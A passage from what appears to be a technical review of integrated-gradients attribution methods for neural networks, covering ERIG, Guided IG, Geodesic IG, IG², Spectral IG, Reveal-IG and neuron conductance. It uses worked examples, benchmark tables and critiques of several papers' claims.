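The appendices contain no discussion of this problem. According to the main text, the shares become nearly equal at high temperatures and stop separating informative features from uninformative ones. The closest test uses FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic bird images assembled from labelled parts. It checks whether an explanation marks parts as important when removing them hardly affects the output. ERIG did best among the path methods on all three networks. On ResNet-50 it scored 0.872, against 0.810 for IG. But a part counts as important only if its share of the total attribution passes a threshold. A little attribution spread over the whole image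 would rarely push an irrelevant part over that threshold, so the test is poorly suited to detecting it.

### The stability bound

ERIG's main claimed advantage is stability, meaning that a tiny change to the input should not produce a very different attribution map. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* splits the change in the map into two parts. One comes from the network's response, because the output now changes at different rates along the path. The other comes from the shares, because the gradients have changed too.

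The bound assumes that the output changes by at most L units per unit of distance in input space, and the gradient by at most K. Let D be the distance from baseline to input and ε the size of the change to the input. Ignoring terms in ε², the change in the attributions is at most

(L + ½KD) × ε + L²KD × ε/(2τ).

The first term bounds the network's response and does not contain τ. The second bounds the effect of the shares. A softmax at temperature τ can change by at most 1/(2τ) times the change in the squared gradients, and the assumptions bound that change. Doubling the temperature therefore halves the second term.

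This explains why a higher temperature makes the map more stable, but a bound of this kind doesn't show that the map is informative. As τ grows without limit, the second term vanishes, but every feature gets the same attribution, so the map carries no information. The bound also can't be used to choose τ, because L and K are generally too hard to compute for deep networks.

The second assumption also fails for ReLU networks, whose gradients jump, so the paper applies the bound to a slightly smoothed copy of the network. K can grow as the copy gets closer to the original, which weakens the guarantee.

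Spreading credit evenly also keeps absolute changes in the attribution map small for a simpler reason. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If the total attribution changes by 1, the map moves a Euclidean distance of 1 when the whole change falls on one value, but only 1/√150,528, or about 0.003, when all the values share it equally. This effect may account for part of ERIG's large measured lead in stability. ERIG performs about as well as IDGI on tests that depend only on the ranking of pixels.

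The weights take little time to compute. On ResNet-101, a step took an average of 1.59 milliseconds with IG, 1.89 with IDGI and 1.98 with ERIG, and the times varied by more than the differences between these averages.

### One sign for every feature

IDGI and ERIG both guarantee that the attributions add up to the change in output, but they never give a feature a negative share of the change in a step. A feature therefore can't lose credit in a step where the output rises or gain credit in one where it falls. IG and IDG don't have this restriction because they keep the signs of each feature's gradient and movement.

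The table compares the four methods on a few functions. Every baseline value is 0, every input value is 1 unless stated otherwise, and τ = 3 for ERIG.

| Function | IG | IDG | IDGI | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 1, 2 | 3, 6 | 0.6, 2.4 | 0.81, 2.19 |
| x₁ + 2x₂, input (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| x₁, with x₂ irrelevant | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.42 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 3, −2 | 3, −2 | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.84, 0.16 |
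| min(5x₁, 1) + 3x₂ − 3x₃ | 1, 3, −3 | 5, 3, −3 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 |

As their designers intended, IDGI and ERIG give most of the credit in the last row to x₁, which produced the rise, and no weight to the flat stretch where x₂ and x₃ cancel. But they give x₃ the same positive credit as x₂, although x₃ pulls the output down. The same fault is clearer in the row for 3x₁ − 2x₂. If that function were a loan model and x₂ an applicant's debts, the debts would appear to have helped the application.

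*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* addresses the concern about non-negative shares in an appendix. A feature can still get a negative attribution if its share is large on parts of the path where the output falls. The paper acknowledges that the signs become coarser, but argues that the sign of the gradient at a single point is unreliable because it can flip from one step to the next.

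To test this, the appendix multiplies each share by the sign of the feature's gradient. In all six networks, the resulting maps overlapped more with the object in the image, with an average overlap of 0.18 to 0.25 instead of 0.11 to 0.16. The paper suggests this is because gradients on the object tend to keep their sign along the path, while those on the background alternate in sign and cancel. Stability and scores on the insertion and deletion tests got worse, so the paper keeps the unsigned version as the default and recommends the signed one for locating objects.

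The signed version no longer gives credit to irrelevant features, because a gradient of zero has no sign. But it doesn't satisfy completeness. For F = x₁ with x₂ irrelevant, x₁ still gets only 0.58, and the other 0.42 isn't assigned to any feature. The signed version also gets the signs right only while the output is rising. For 3x₁ − 2x₂, it gives x₁ 0.84 and x₂ −0.16, and these signs match the features' effects. For the opposite function, 2x₂ − 3x₁, the output falls by 1 and the attributions are the same, although x₁ now lowers the output and x₂ raises it.

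## Changing the path

Path methods do not allow an extra weight, but they do allow a choice of path. A new path reweights the gradients by changing both the inputs at which the method computes them and how far each feature moves at each point, which is the multiplier. Completeness still holds, as it does for every path.

A new path can change only the credit that comes from interactions between features. In the saturation example, F = min(5x₁, 1) + 3x₂ − 3x₃, each term depends on a single feature, so each feature's attribution is the change in its own term. Every path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) therefore gives attributions of 1, 3 and −3. Image classifiers, however, have many interactions between features.

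### Guided IG

Kapishnikov and colleagues wanted a path on which large, irrelevant gradients contribute as little as possible. Ideally it would minimise

Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) × γᵢ′(α)| dα,

which is all the credit given out along the way, ignoring signs. Finding that path would require knowing the network's output for every possible image, so Guided IG uses a greedy rule instead:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
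2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest gradients in absolute value.
3. Move those pixels towards their final values and leave the rest where they are.
4. Credit each moved pixel with its gradient times its movement.
5. Recompute the gradient and repeat until the image is complete.

The method delays changing pixels with large gradients, and those gradients may have shrunk by the time the pixels change. It needs about as much computation as IG, but the steps for one image cannot run in parallel because each depends on the one before.

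No pixel reverses direction, but the path can stray far from the straight line. Halfway along, some pixels may have their final brightness while others are still black. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues divide the straight line into equal segments and run the algorithm on each, which forces the path back to the line at anchor points. More anchors make the result more like IG, and an anchor that lands in a steep region can bring the noise back.

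They measured how well the attributions separate the object, or the signs of disease in a retina scan, from the rest of the image. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The edge detector in the table does not use the network.

| | ImageNet, Inception-v2 | Open Images, ResNet | Retina scans, Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
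| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

Without anchors, Guided IG did best on ordinary photographs but scored below the edge detector on the 165 retina scans. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 anchors as a default.

"Guided Integrated Gradients" also reports attributions around closed loops, from an image through two random points and back. It argues that the correct attributions are zero, because averaging over all paths cancels each loop against its reverse. Guided IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than IG's. A method whose attributions are smaller overall would also do well on this test, so this result is weaker evidence than the first test's.

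Later comparisons of Guided IG with IG are mixed. In Murphy and Shrestha's ImageNet test, Guided IG beat IG on all four measures for both networks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports that Guided IG did worse than IG on two of three networks when tested on photographs of pets.

### The path of least resistance

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, begin with a two-dimensional example where the straight-line path fails. They trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Its output is nearly constant except at a steep boundary between the crescents. Points well inside the upper crescent all have almost the same output, so one would expect similar attributions. But IG gives some of them a large positive attribution for one coordinate and a large negative one for the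 other. These are the points whose straight-line path from the baseline runs mostly through the steep region.

The same problem occurs with the simple function F = min(10(x₂ − x₁), 1), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1.2). F is steep in a diagonal band, and the straight path from baseline to input runs almost parallel to this band, staying inside it for half the path's length. The gradient there is (−10, 10), so the attributions are −5 and 6, although the output rises by only 1. Guided IG follows the same path, because the two partial derivatives always have the same magnitude.

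| Route | x₁ | x₂ | Total change in output | Distance × gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −5 | 6 | 1 | 11.0 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | −10 | 11 | 21 | 29.7 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Across the ramp at right angles, then over the flat part | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |

Geodesic IG replaces the straight line with a geodesic, a shortest path under a metric built from the network's gradients. Under this metric, a small step δ has length |∇F · δ|, the size of the change in output it produces. The length of a path is then the total amount by which the output rises and falls along it.

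This length cannot do what Salek and Enguehard want, because three of the four routes in the table tie at 1, as does any other route on which the output never falls. Moving along a steep slope adds no length as long as the output stays level. They acknowledge that shortest paths are not unique in flat regions, but with two or more features the ambiguity arises everywhere.

Their algorithms use a different length, the distance travelled times the size of the gradient, which does penalise the straight line here. For data with few features, they link each sample point to its 15 nearest neighbours, weight each link by this length, and find the shortest route from baseline to input. For images, they start from the straight line and shift the intermediate points to reduce the gradients while staying close to the line. Two of the printed formulas need correcting. The penalty on large gradients has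 a minus sign, which would reward them, and the attribution formula multiplies each segment's gradient by the feature's total change from baseline to input instead of its change over that segment.

### Strong completeness

In the first version of the work, Salek and Enguehard proposed an axiom called strong completeness:

Σᵢ |Aᵢ| = |F(x) − F(x′)|.

They later renamed it no-cancellation completeness because it does not imply ordinary completeness. They compare it to requiring that a financial ledger have no hidden offsetting transactions, and they claim to prove that a path satisfies it if and only if the path is a geodesic under their metric.

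The theorem is false. For F = x₁ − x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), every path gives attributions of 2 and −1. Their absolute values sum to 3, but the output rises by 1, so no path satisfies the axiom. The proof assumes that a geodesic always follows the gradient, which here is (1, −1), but a path that did so would never reach (2, 1). The uniqueness claim is also false, because for F = x₁ + 2x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), every path without reversals satisfies the axiom.

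The axiom is also questionable as a goal, because attributions that offset each other can be correct. In a loan model like 3x₁ − 2x₂, where x₂ is debt, debt counts against the applicant, and an explanation should include that. The ledger comparison does fit the attributions of −5 and 6 in the table, since another path removes that offset.

The route of least resistance is not always sensible either. In the last row of the table, it crosses the ramp by first lowering x₁ slightly below its baseline value. This gives x₁ a credit of ½, although x₁ is higher in the input than in the baseline and raising it can only lower the output. A path without reversals could not give that result. Reversals also explain how geodesic IG can credit black pixels when the baseline is black, as Salek and Enguehard show for a photograph of dark jets. A pixel that brightens and then darkens again along the path can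 receive attribution, like the unchanged feature in Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample.

On the crescents, Salek and Enguehard ranked points by the total size of their attributions and checked how many of the top half the network placed in the upper crescent. With scores summed over noise levels, a perfect ranking gets 0.60 and a random one gets 0.30. Geodesic IG scored 0.531, compared with 0.520 for removing one feature at a time, 0.487 for IG and 0.361 for Guided IG. On 100 photographs, masking the pixels ranked highest by Geodesic IG lowered the predicted probability more than masking those ranked highest by IG, with scores of 0.27 and 0.21. They report no confidence intervals but argue that the gap is large enough to be meaningful with 100 images.

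The method took about 14 minutes per photograph, compared with one second for IG. The paper's defense is that the algorithms are only a proof of concept and that the theory is the main contribution. Given the counterexamples, the experiments are a better reason than the theory to take the method seriously.

### IG²: a path with its own baseline

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, build the path backwards from the input. They pick a reference image from another class and, at each step, change the input's pixels in the direction that brings the network's internal representation closest to that of the reference. The endpoint of this search becomes the baseline, and IG² integrates the gradients of the original class along the path. The name refers to the two gradients that the method multiplies, one from the prediction and one from the search.

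One example compares integrated gradients (IG) with IG² on the function max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the input (3, 3). From the baseline (0, 0), IG gives x₂ no credit, because x₁ is larger than x₂ − 1 along the whole straight path. IG² ends its search for a baseline at (0, 1) and gives both features some credit. Because the baseline and the path both changed, the comparison does not show which one caused the different result.

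The choice of baseline can change what an attribution means. The loan model 3x₁ − 2x₂ has an output of 1 at (1, 1). If IG² searches for an output of 0, using the output itself as the representation, it lowers x₁ and raises x₂, ending at about (0.77, 1.15). The attributions are 0.69 and 0.31, the same as IDGI's. They are correct for that baseline, since the applicant has less debt than the baseline applicant. But a user who reads 0.31 as "debt helped" without looking at the baseline will be misled.

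On ImageNet, IG² scored 0.805 for separating the object from the background, compared with 0.536 for IG and 0.599 for Guided IG. *Spectral Integrated Gradients* found weaker results for IG² using DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score. IG² still beat IG on ImageNet, but on photographs of flowers with ResNet-18 it scored 0.019, compared with 0.177 for IG. EAP-GP later applied the idea of a gradient-built path to edges in language models.

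### When the path depends on the model

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a path method as one whose path depends only on the input and the baseline. The paths in Guided IG, geodesic IG and IG² also depend on the network, so theorems about path methods in this sense do not cover them, and the first property they lose is linearity.

For F = x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two gradients are equal along the diagonal, so Guided IG moves both features together and attributes ½ to each. Now add a small term, 0.01x₁. At the start, the gradient is 0.01 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so x₂ moves first. Its gradient stays at 0 because x₁ has not moved, so its attribution is 0. Then x₁ moves with a gradient of 1.01 and gets 1.01. A linear method would give 0.51 and 0.5. If the small term is 0.01x₂ instead, x₂ gets 1.01 and x₁ gets 0, so a 1% change in the function determines which feature gets all the attribution.

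Changing the units has a similar effect. If x₁ is measured in units half as large, its gradient halves, so x₁ moves first and x₂ receives all the attribution.

Without linearity, the attributions for an average of several networks are no longer the average of their attributions. A user also cannot subtract the attributions for "dog" from those for "cat" to find out why the network scored one class higher than the other.

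Kapishnikov and colleagues list additivity, which is part of linearity, among the properties that need further study. They defend Guided IG on symmetry by arguing that it treats interchangeable features equally for the particular function under study, and that in practice people always explain a particular function. This is a fair answer for symmetry, but it does not help with linearity, which compares attributions across functions.

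A path that avoids steep regions may also avoid some of the evidence. It cannot avoid all of it, because any difference in output between baseline and input has to arise somewhere along the path, and completeness ensures that the change is credited to some feature. But the path determines where the change happens, and therefore which features get the credit. In the product example, Guided IG moves x₂ only when doing so has no effect. Something similar may explain the poor result on retina scans, where a few small lesions matter and their pixels could well have large gradients, but Kapishnikov and colleagues did not test this.

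### From coarse to fine

A path that does not depend on the network can also avoid noise. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) introduced Blur IG, which starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Since the blurred copy is the baseline, the user does not have to choose a baseline colour, and black pixels can receive credit.

Spectral IG treats the difference between input and baseline as a matrix, one for each colour channel, and splits it into a sum of simple patterns by singular value decomposition. The patterns with the largest singular values hold the broad structure of the image, and the smallest hold fine texture and noise. The path adds the large ones first. A pattern with singular value σₖ starts to appear at

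α = (1 − ω)(1 − σₖ/σ₁)

and is fully present a distance ω later, where σ₁ is the largest singular value. With the default ω = 0.4, the largest pattern grows from α = 0 to 0.4, one half as large from 0.3 to 0.7, and the very smallest from 0.6 to 1. Setting ω = 1 makes them all grow together, which is ordinary IG. The decomposition adds only about 16% to IG's running time.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients* compared the following methods by DiffID on ImageNet. The last two use a generative model to keep the path close to real images.

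| | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.257 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |
| Enhanced IG | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.191 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |

The two coarse-to-fine methods scored higher than both Guided IG and IG², even though they choose their paths without using the network. It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from the path. In the test on 500 images, switching from a black baseline to a blurred one almost doubled IG's score, to 0.304, but lowered spectral IG's from 0.345 to 0.314. The better baseline for IG thus removed nearly all of spectral IG's advantage, though spectral IG remains the safer choice for a user who does not know which baseline to pick.

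The singular value decomposition gives the closest approximation to the full difference for any given number of patterns. According to the paper, this justifies how it builds the path, not the faithfulness of the attributions. The link between large patterns and meaningful structure is also specific to images. In a pilot study on text, spectral IG came close to IG only when ω was large, which makes the two paths nearly the same.

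### Reveal-IG: distributions instead of single inputs

All of these paths consist of single inputs. In Reveal-IG, Murphy and Shrestha instead move through probability distributions that narrow around the input. For an image, each colour value has a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. At the start, every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, in units that match the overall spread of pixel values. At the end, the mean is the pixel's actual value and the standard deviation is 0.25. The method explains G, the average output over images drawn from the distribution, and gives pixel i

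aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂G/∂μᵢ × μᵢ′ + ∂G/∂σᵢ × σᵢ′] dα.

For F = x² at x = 2, the average output is μ² + σ². The change in the mean contributes 4 and the shrinking spread contributes −0.94, so the attribution is 3.06, whereas IG with a baseline of 0 gives 4. Completeness holds for the average output because the attribution equals its rise from 1 to 4.06.

For images, Reveal-IG is equivalent to averaging path attributions over random paths, although Murphy and Shrestha contrast it with methods that average over sampled paths. A random image from the distribution can be written as z = μ + σε, where ε is an image of pure noise. If ε stays fixed while μ and σ change, z traces a path from the noise image to the input with a quarter of the same noise added. By the chain rule, the quantity in brackets in the formula is the average of ∂F/∂zᵢ × zᵢ′ over noise images. If μ and σ change at steady rates, the paths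 are straight, and the method is IG averaged over noise baselines with some noise left in the input.

This also means that Reveal-IG is linear when the final standard deviation is fixed, since the paths do not depend on the network. Murphy and Shrestha tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with these results for ResNet-50:

| | IG | Guided IG | IDG | Blur IG | Reveal-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
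| Insertion minus deletion, positive attributions only | 0.076 | 0.104 | 0.100 | 0.085 | 0.234 |
| Insertion minus deletion, ranked by size | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.177 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Share of positive attribution on the object | 0.518 | 0.579 | 0.614 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| Correlation with the effect of removing random sets of pixels | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.080 |

Reveal-IG is far ahead in the first row, which depends on the sign of each attribution (whether a pixel supports the class or counts against it), but level with Blur IG when only the size of the attributions matters. Even its correlation of 0.080 in the last row is weak in absolute terms.

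About 70% of the method's gain over IG depends on stopping the path short of the input, while some noise remains. When Murphy and Shrestha let the standard deviation of the noise shrink to 1/256, so that the path ended almost exactly at the input, the score in the first row fell from 0.234 to 0.124. Stopping short means that the method explains the average output for noisy copies of the photograph. They acknowledge that completeness applies to this average and not to the output for the photograph itself. The method took 1.1 seconds per image, seven times as long as IG.

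For tabular data, Reveal-IG draws each feature's value from the training set, gradually favouring values close to the feature's actual value. It doesn't need the model's gradients, so it also works for decision trees. On three regression datasets, it was usually more stable than the other methods under small changes to the input, but KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, was slightly better at identifying which features raise or lower the prediction. On one dataset, Reveal-IG took about 1,000 times as long as IG.

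### Do the intermediate inputs resemble real data?

Training shapes a network's behaviour mainly on realistic inputs. Two networks could agree on every real photograph but respond differently to the dim or half-finished images along a path, and so get different attributions for the same predictions. The problem is worse for data that cannot be blended. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) points out that a straight line between two genotypes passes through combinations the data do not support.

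Most of the new paths still pass through unrealistic images. Guided IG produces images in which some pixels have reached their final values while others are still black. Reveal-IG adds independent noise to every pixel without accounting for correlations between neighbouring pixels, as Murphy and Shrestha admit. Blur IG arguably does best, since blurred photographs exist.

Zhuo and Ge claim that the baselines IG² finds are close to real data because their representations match those of a real image, but matching the representation does not guarantee realistic pixels. The search uses the same kind of gradient steps as an adversarial attack, which makes small changes to an image to fool a network, except that IG² doesn't keep the changes small. Zhuo and Ge themselves say the images such attacks produce are usually unrealistic.

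A more direct approach is to build the path with a generative model. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) describes several such methods. Manifold IG follows the shortest curved route through the compressed codes of a variational autoencoder, a network trained to encode images and reconstruct them. DDPath uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into images step by step. The DDPath path may not end at the input, in which case completeness does not hold for the actual prediction.

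In the DiffID comparison, both autoencoder-based methods scored within 0.01 of plain IG on all three networks. Realism may matter less than people hoped, or the autoencoder's images may not have been realistic enough. DiffID may also be a poor test of whether realism helps, because it removes pixels and so feeds the network unrealistic images too.

When a generative model is unavailable or unreliable, the path can go through real examples. The genotype method routes it through individuals in the training data. Discretized integrated gradients, a method for text, moves each intermediate point to the embedding of an actual word.

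Salek and Enguehard argue that a path confined to plausible images may obscure a network's reliance on a shortcut, whereas a path shaped by the network's own gradients may make it more visible. Strange intermediate images can therefore be useful for auditing a network, but when the goal is to explain why it classified one photograph as it did, they add credit for behaviour that the photograph never triggers.

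## Weights set by the change in activation

When an input moves in a straight line from the baseline, the activations of the hidden neurons usually follow a curve. A method that scores neurons therefore needs a rule for how much weight to give a gradient when the neuron's activation is changing fast, slowly or not at all.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons illustrates the options. The input x goes from the baseline, 0, to 1. The neurons compute h₁ = x² and h₂ = x, and the output is F = h₁h₂ = x³, which also rises from 0 to 1.

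| At position α | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | α² | α |
| Rate of change of the activation | 2α | 1 |
| Gradient of the output with respect to the neuron | α | α² |

Both neurons go from 0 to 1, but h₁ does most of its rising late.

### Internal influence

One option is to leave the neuron's movement out altogether. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, average the gradient with respect to the neuron over a set of inputs that the user chooses. The set can be a single image, all images of a class, or the blends between a baseline and an input. In the last case the score, known as internal influence, is

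Infⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ dα,

which is ½ for h₁ and ⅓ for h₂.

They derive this average from axioms. If the function is linear, a feature's influence must equal its coefficient. Two functions with the same gradient for a feature at every input in the set must give that feature the same influence. When the user mixes several sets of inputs, the influences must mix in the same proportions. At a single input, a function has the same gradient for a feature as some linear function, so the first two axioms make the influence there equal to the gradient. The third extends this to any set of inputs. Two more axioms extend the result to neurons. One of them requires a neuron that exactly reproduces an input to have the same influence as that input.

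The axiom about coefficients makes influence different from attribution. For F = 3x₁, the influence of x₁ is 3 however far x₁ moves, while its attribution is 3 times the distance it moves. Influences therefore need not sum to the change in output, and in the example they sum to 5/6.

Leino and colleagues tested the measure on the image classifier VGG16. They kept only the units in one layer with the strongest influence on a class, then checked how well the reduced network recognised that class. The share of chainsaw images it recognised rose from 14% to 71%, but only to 21% when they chose the units by activation. Four other classes also improved, with no false positives in any of them. They used the number of units that worked best for each class, which exaggerates the gain over the full network but not the comparison with activation.

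### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start from IG instead. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to input i is a sum over the neurons in a layer, with one term ∂F/∂hⱼ × ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ for each neuron. The conductance of neuron j keeps only that neuron's terms and adds them over all the inputs:

Condⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ × ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ dα.

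Informally, a neuron's conductance is the part of the IG attribution that flows through the neuron. In the example, the IG attribution of x is the integral of 3α², which is 1. The part of 3α² that passes through h₁ is α × 2α = 2α², and the part that passes through h₂ is α². Integrating these gives a conductance of ⅔ for h₁ and ⅓ for h₂.

Completeness holds within each layer, because the terms for all its neurons add up to IG. A neuron gets 0 if its activation never changes along the path or if the output doesn't depend on it. If the rest of the network is linear, each neuron gets its coefficient times the total change in its activation.

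Conductance also handles saturation. In Dhamdhere and colleagues' example, the input x goes from 0 to 1, a neuron computes y = 2x, and the output stays at 1 once y reaches 1. The paper prints the output as max(y, 1), but only min(y, 1) fits this description. With min, this is the function from the first saturation example, so gradient × activation assigns the neuron 0, while its conductance is 1. The misprint is easy to miss because max(y, 1) also rises by 1, from 1 to 2, and gives the same conductance.

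Another of their examples, meant to show that gradient × activation can be far too large, also needs correcting. It uses a neuron with activation y, an output of max(y − 1, 0) and an input just below 1. The gradient there is 0, so gradient × activation is 0, which is correct. The example works if the input is just above 1. At an input of 1.1, the output and the conductance are both 0.1, while gradient × activation is 1.1.

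Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the opposite sign to the change in output. Suppose a layer's only neuron computes −x and the output equals the neuron's value. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1. The neuron's conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1, which they find highly undesirable because the layer has no other neuron.

Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures how sensitive the output is to a neuron, and they see no reason why such a measure should satisfy completeness. They point out that in voting theory, one standard index of power satisfies completeness and another doesn't, and the right choice depends on how independent the voters are. Their defence works for this example, because raising the neuron's activation would raise the output, so +1 correctly measures sensitivity. It is wrong only if read as the neuron's share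 of the change in output.

### A path through the hidden layer

Dhamdhere and colleagues' formula seems to require the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input. Their implementation scaled so poorly that they limited one of their main experiments to 100 images. A few months later, *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that most of those derivatives are unnecessary.

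1. On the straight path, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate at which input i moves, dxᵢ/dα.
2. Moving the sum over inputs inside the integral gives ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ × Σᵢ (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ × dxᵢ/dα) dα.
3. By the chain rule, the inner sum is simply the rate at which the neuron's activation changes, dhⱼ/dα.

The result is

Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ × dhⱼ/dα dα.

This is the general formula for a path method, with the neuron in place of the input feature. The path is the curve that the whole layer traces while the input moves in a straight line. In the example, the curve is h₁ = h₂². The calculation is the same as for x₁x₂ along the curve x₂ = x₁², which gave ⅓ and ⅔.

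A computer can now estimate conductance by recording each neuron's activation at every step and multiplying its change by the gradient:

Condⱼ ≈ Σₖ ∂F/∂hⱼ(xᵏ) × (hⱼ(xᵏ) − hⱼ(xᵏ⁻¹)),

where xᵏ is the input after k steps. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje call this neuron integrated gradients. It takes about as long as ordinary IG, and every layer can share the same blended inputs.

With ten steps, the example gives 0.715 and 0.385, which sum to 1.1 instead of 1. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) takes the gradient at the start of each step instead of the end, which gives 0.615 and 0.285, a sum of 0.9. Averaging the two versions gives 0.665 and 0.335, which sum to 1. For a product of two neurons, this average has exactly the right total with any number of steps.

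### Averaging the gradient separately

IG multiplies a feature's total change by its average gradient. Doing the same for neurons can give scores that don't sum to the change in output. In the example, both neurons have a total change of 1 and their average gradients are ½ and ⅓, so their scores are ½ and ⅓. These sum to 5/6, but the output rose by 1.

The shortcut fails because the average of a product is generally different from the product of the averages. Write g(α) for the gradient with respect to the neuron and h′(α) for the neuron's rate of change. Then

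∫₀¹ g × h′ dα − (∫₀¹ g dα) × (∫₀¹ h′ dα) = Cov(g, h′),

where the covariance treats every position on the path as equally likely. The first term is conductance and the second is the shortcut. The covariance is positive if the gradient tends to be large where the neuron moves fast. For h₁ both quantities grow with α and the covariance is 1/6, exactly the difference between ⅔ and ½. For h₂ the rate of change is constant, so the covariance is 0 and both methods give ⅓. Added up over a layer, the covariances equal the shortcut's completeness error.

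The shortcut is therefore exact if either the neuron's rate of change or its gradient is constant along the path. Input features always change at a constant rate under IG, and a neuron's gradient is constant if the rest of the network is linear from its layer onward. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the shortcut a reasonable approximation to conductance for neurons that change at a fairly steady rate. EAP-IG uses the same shortcut for edges.

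The error can reverse a ranking. Suppose F = h₁² + 0.8h₂, with h₁ = x² and h₂ = x as before. The first term rises by 1 and the second by 0.8, and the neurons do not interact, so h₁ should rank first. Conductance gives 1 and 0.8. The shortcut gives ⅔ and 0.8 because it weights all gradients along the path equally, including the small ones near the baseline, where h₁ hardly changes. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks separate branches of a sum by how much each changes the output, and that the shortcut does not always do so.

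The difference could also matter on a plateau. Sundararajan and colleagues found that in GoogLeNet the activations of inner layers level off early in the path, along with the output. Conductance gives little weight to a gradient once its neuron's activation has stopped changing, whereas the shortcut counts all the plateau's gradients in full. But if the activation keeps changing while the output is flat, conductance still counts the gradient. For example, if a hidden layer copies the inputs in the earlier example, F = min(5x₁, 1) + 3x₂ − 3x₃, its activations keep changing on the plateau and its neurons' conductances are 1, 3 and −3, the same as the attributions under IG.

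### The tests of 2018

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three other scores on GoogLeNet. They scored each filter, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image, by summing its neurons' scores. For each of 100 images, they switched off the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. They repeated this for the other scores, apparently with each score's own top ten, so the correlations may not all cover the same filters. A second experiment used 100 sentences and a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

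| Correlation with the effect of switching a filter off | Image network | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Conductance did much better than internal influence but worse than gradient × activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues say gradient × activation did better because the test switches off one filter at a time, which is close to computing a gradient. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same argument as a formula. If a neuron has activation 2 and gradient 3, setting it to 0 should lower the output by about 2 × 3 = 6, so gradient × activation directly estimates what the test measures. The explanation is convincing, but it makes the 0.79 weaker evidence for conductance than it might seem.

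The paper explains the negative correlation of internal influence by the factors that the method leaves out. One of these, the word embedding, was mostly negative in the sentiment network. This explanation is incomplete if the filters use ReLU, as the paper implies. Activations are then never negative, so gradient × activation has the same sign as the gradient at the input, yet it agreed with the test almost perfectly. The negative correlation would have to come from gradients elsewhere on the path, or from differences in size between filters.

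Switching off the filters with the highest conductance changed the image network's prediction after 3.7 filters on average, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images.

The feature-selection test doesn't favour gradient × activation in the same way. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five ImageNet classes, one of dogs, one of boats and two random. Using about 30 images per class, they picked the filters with the highest average score for any class. They then trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone and tested it on about 20 other images per class.

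| Accuracy over the four sets (%) | 5 filters | 10 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 60.5 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 72.5 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 84.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 87.8 |

Conductance ranked first throughout, though its lead over gradient × activation shrank from 12 points to 3 as the number of filters grew. With only about 400 test images, the smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

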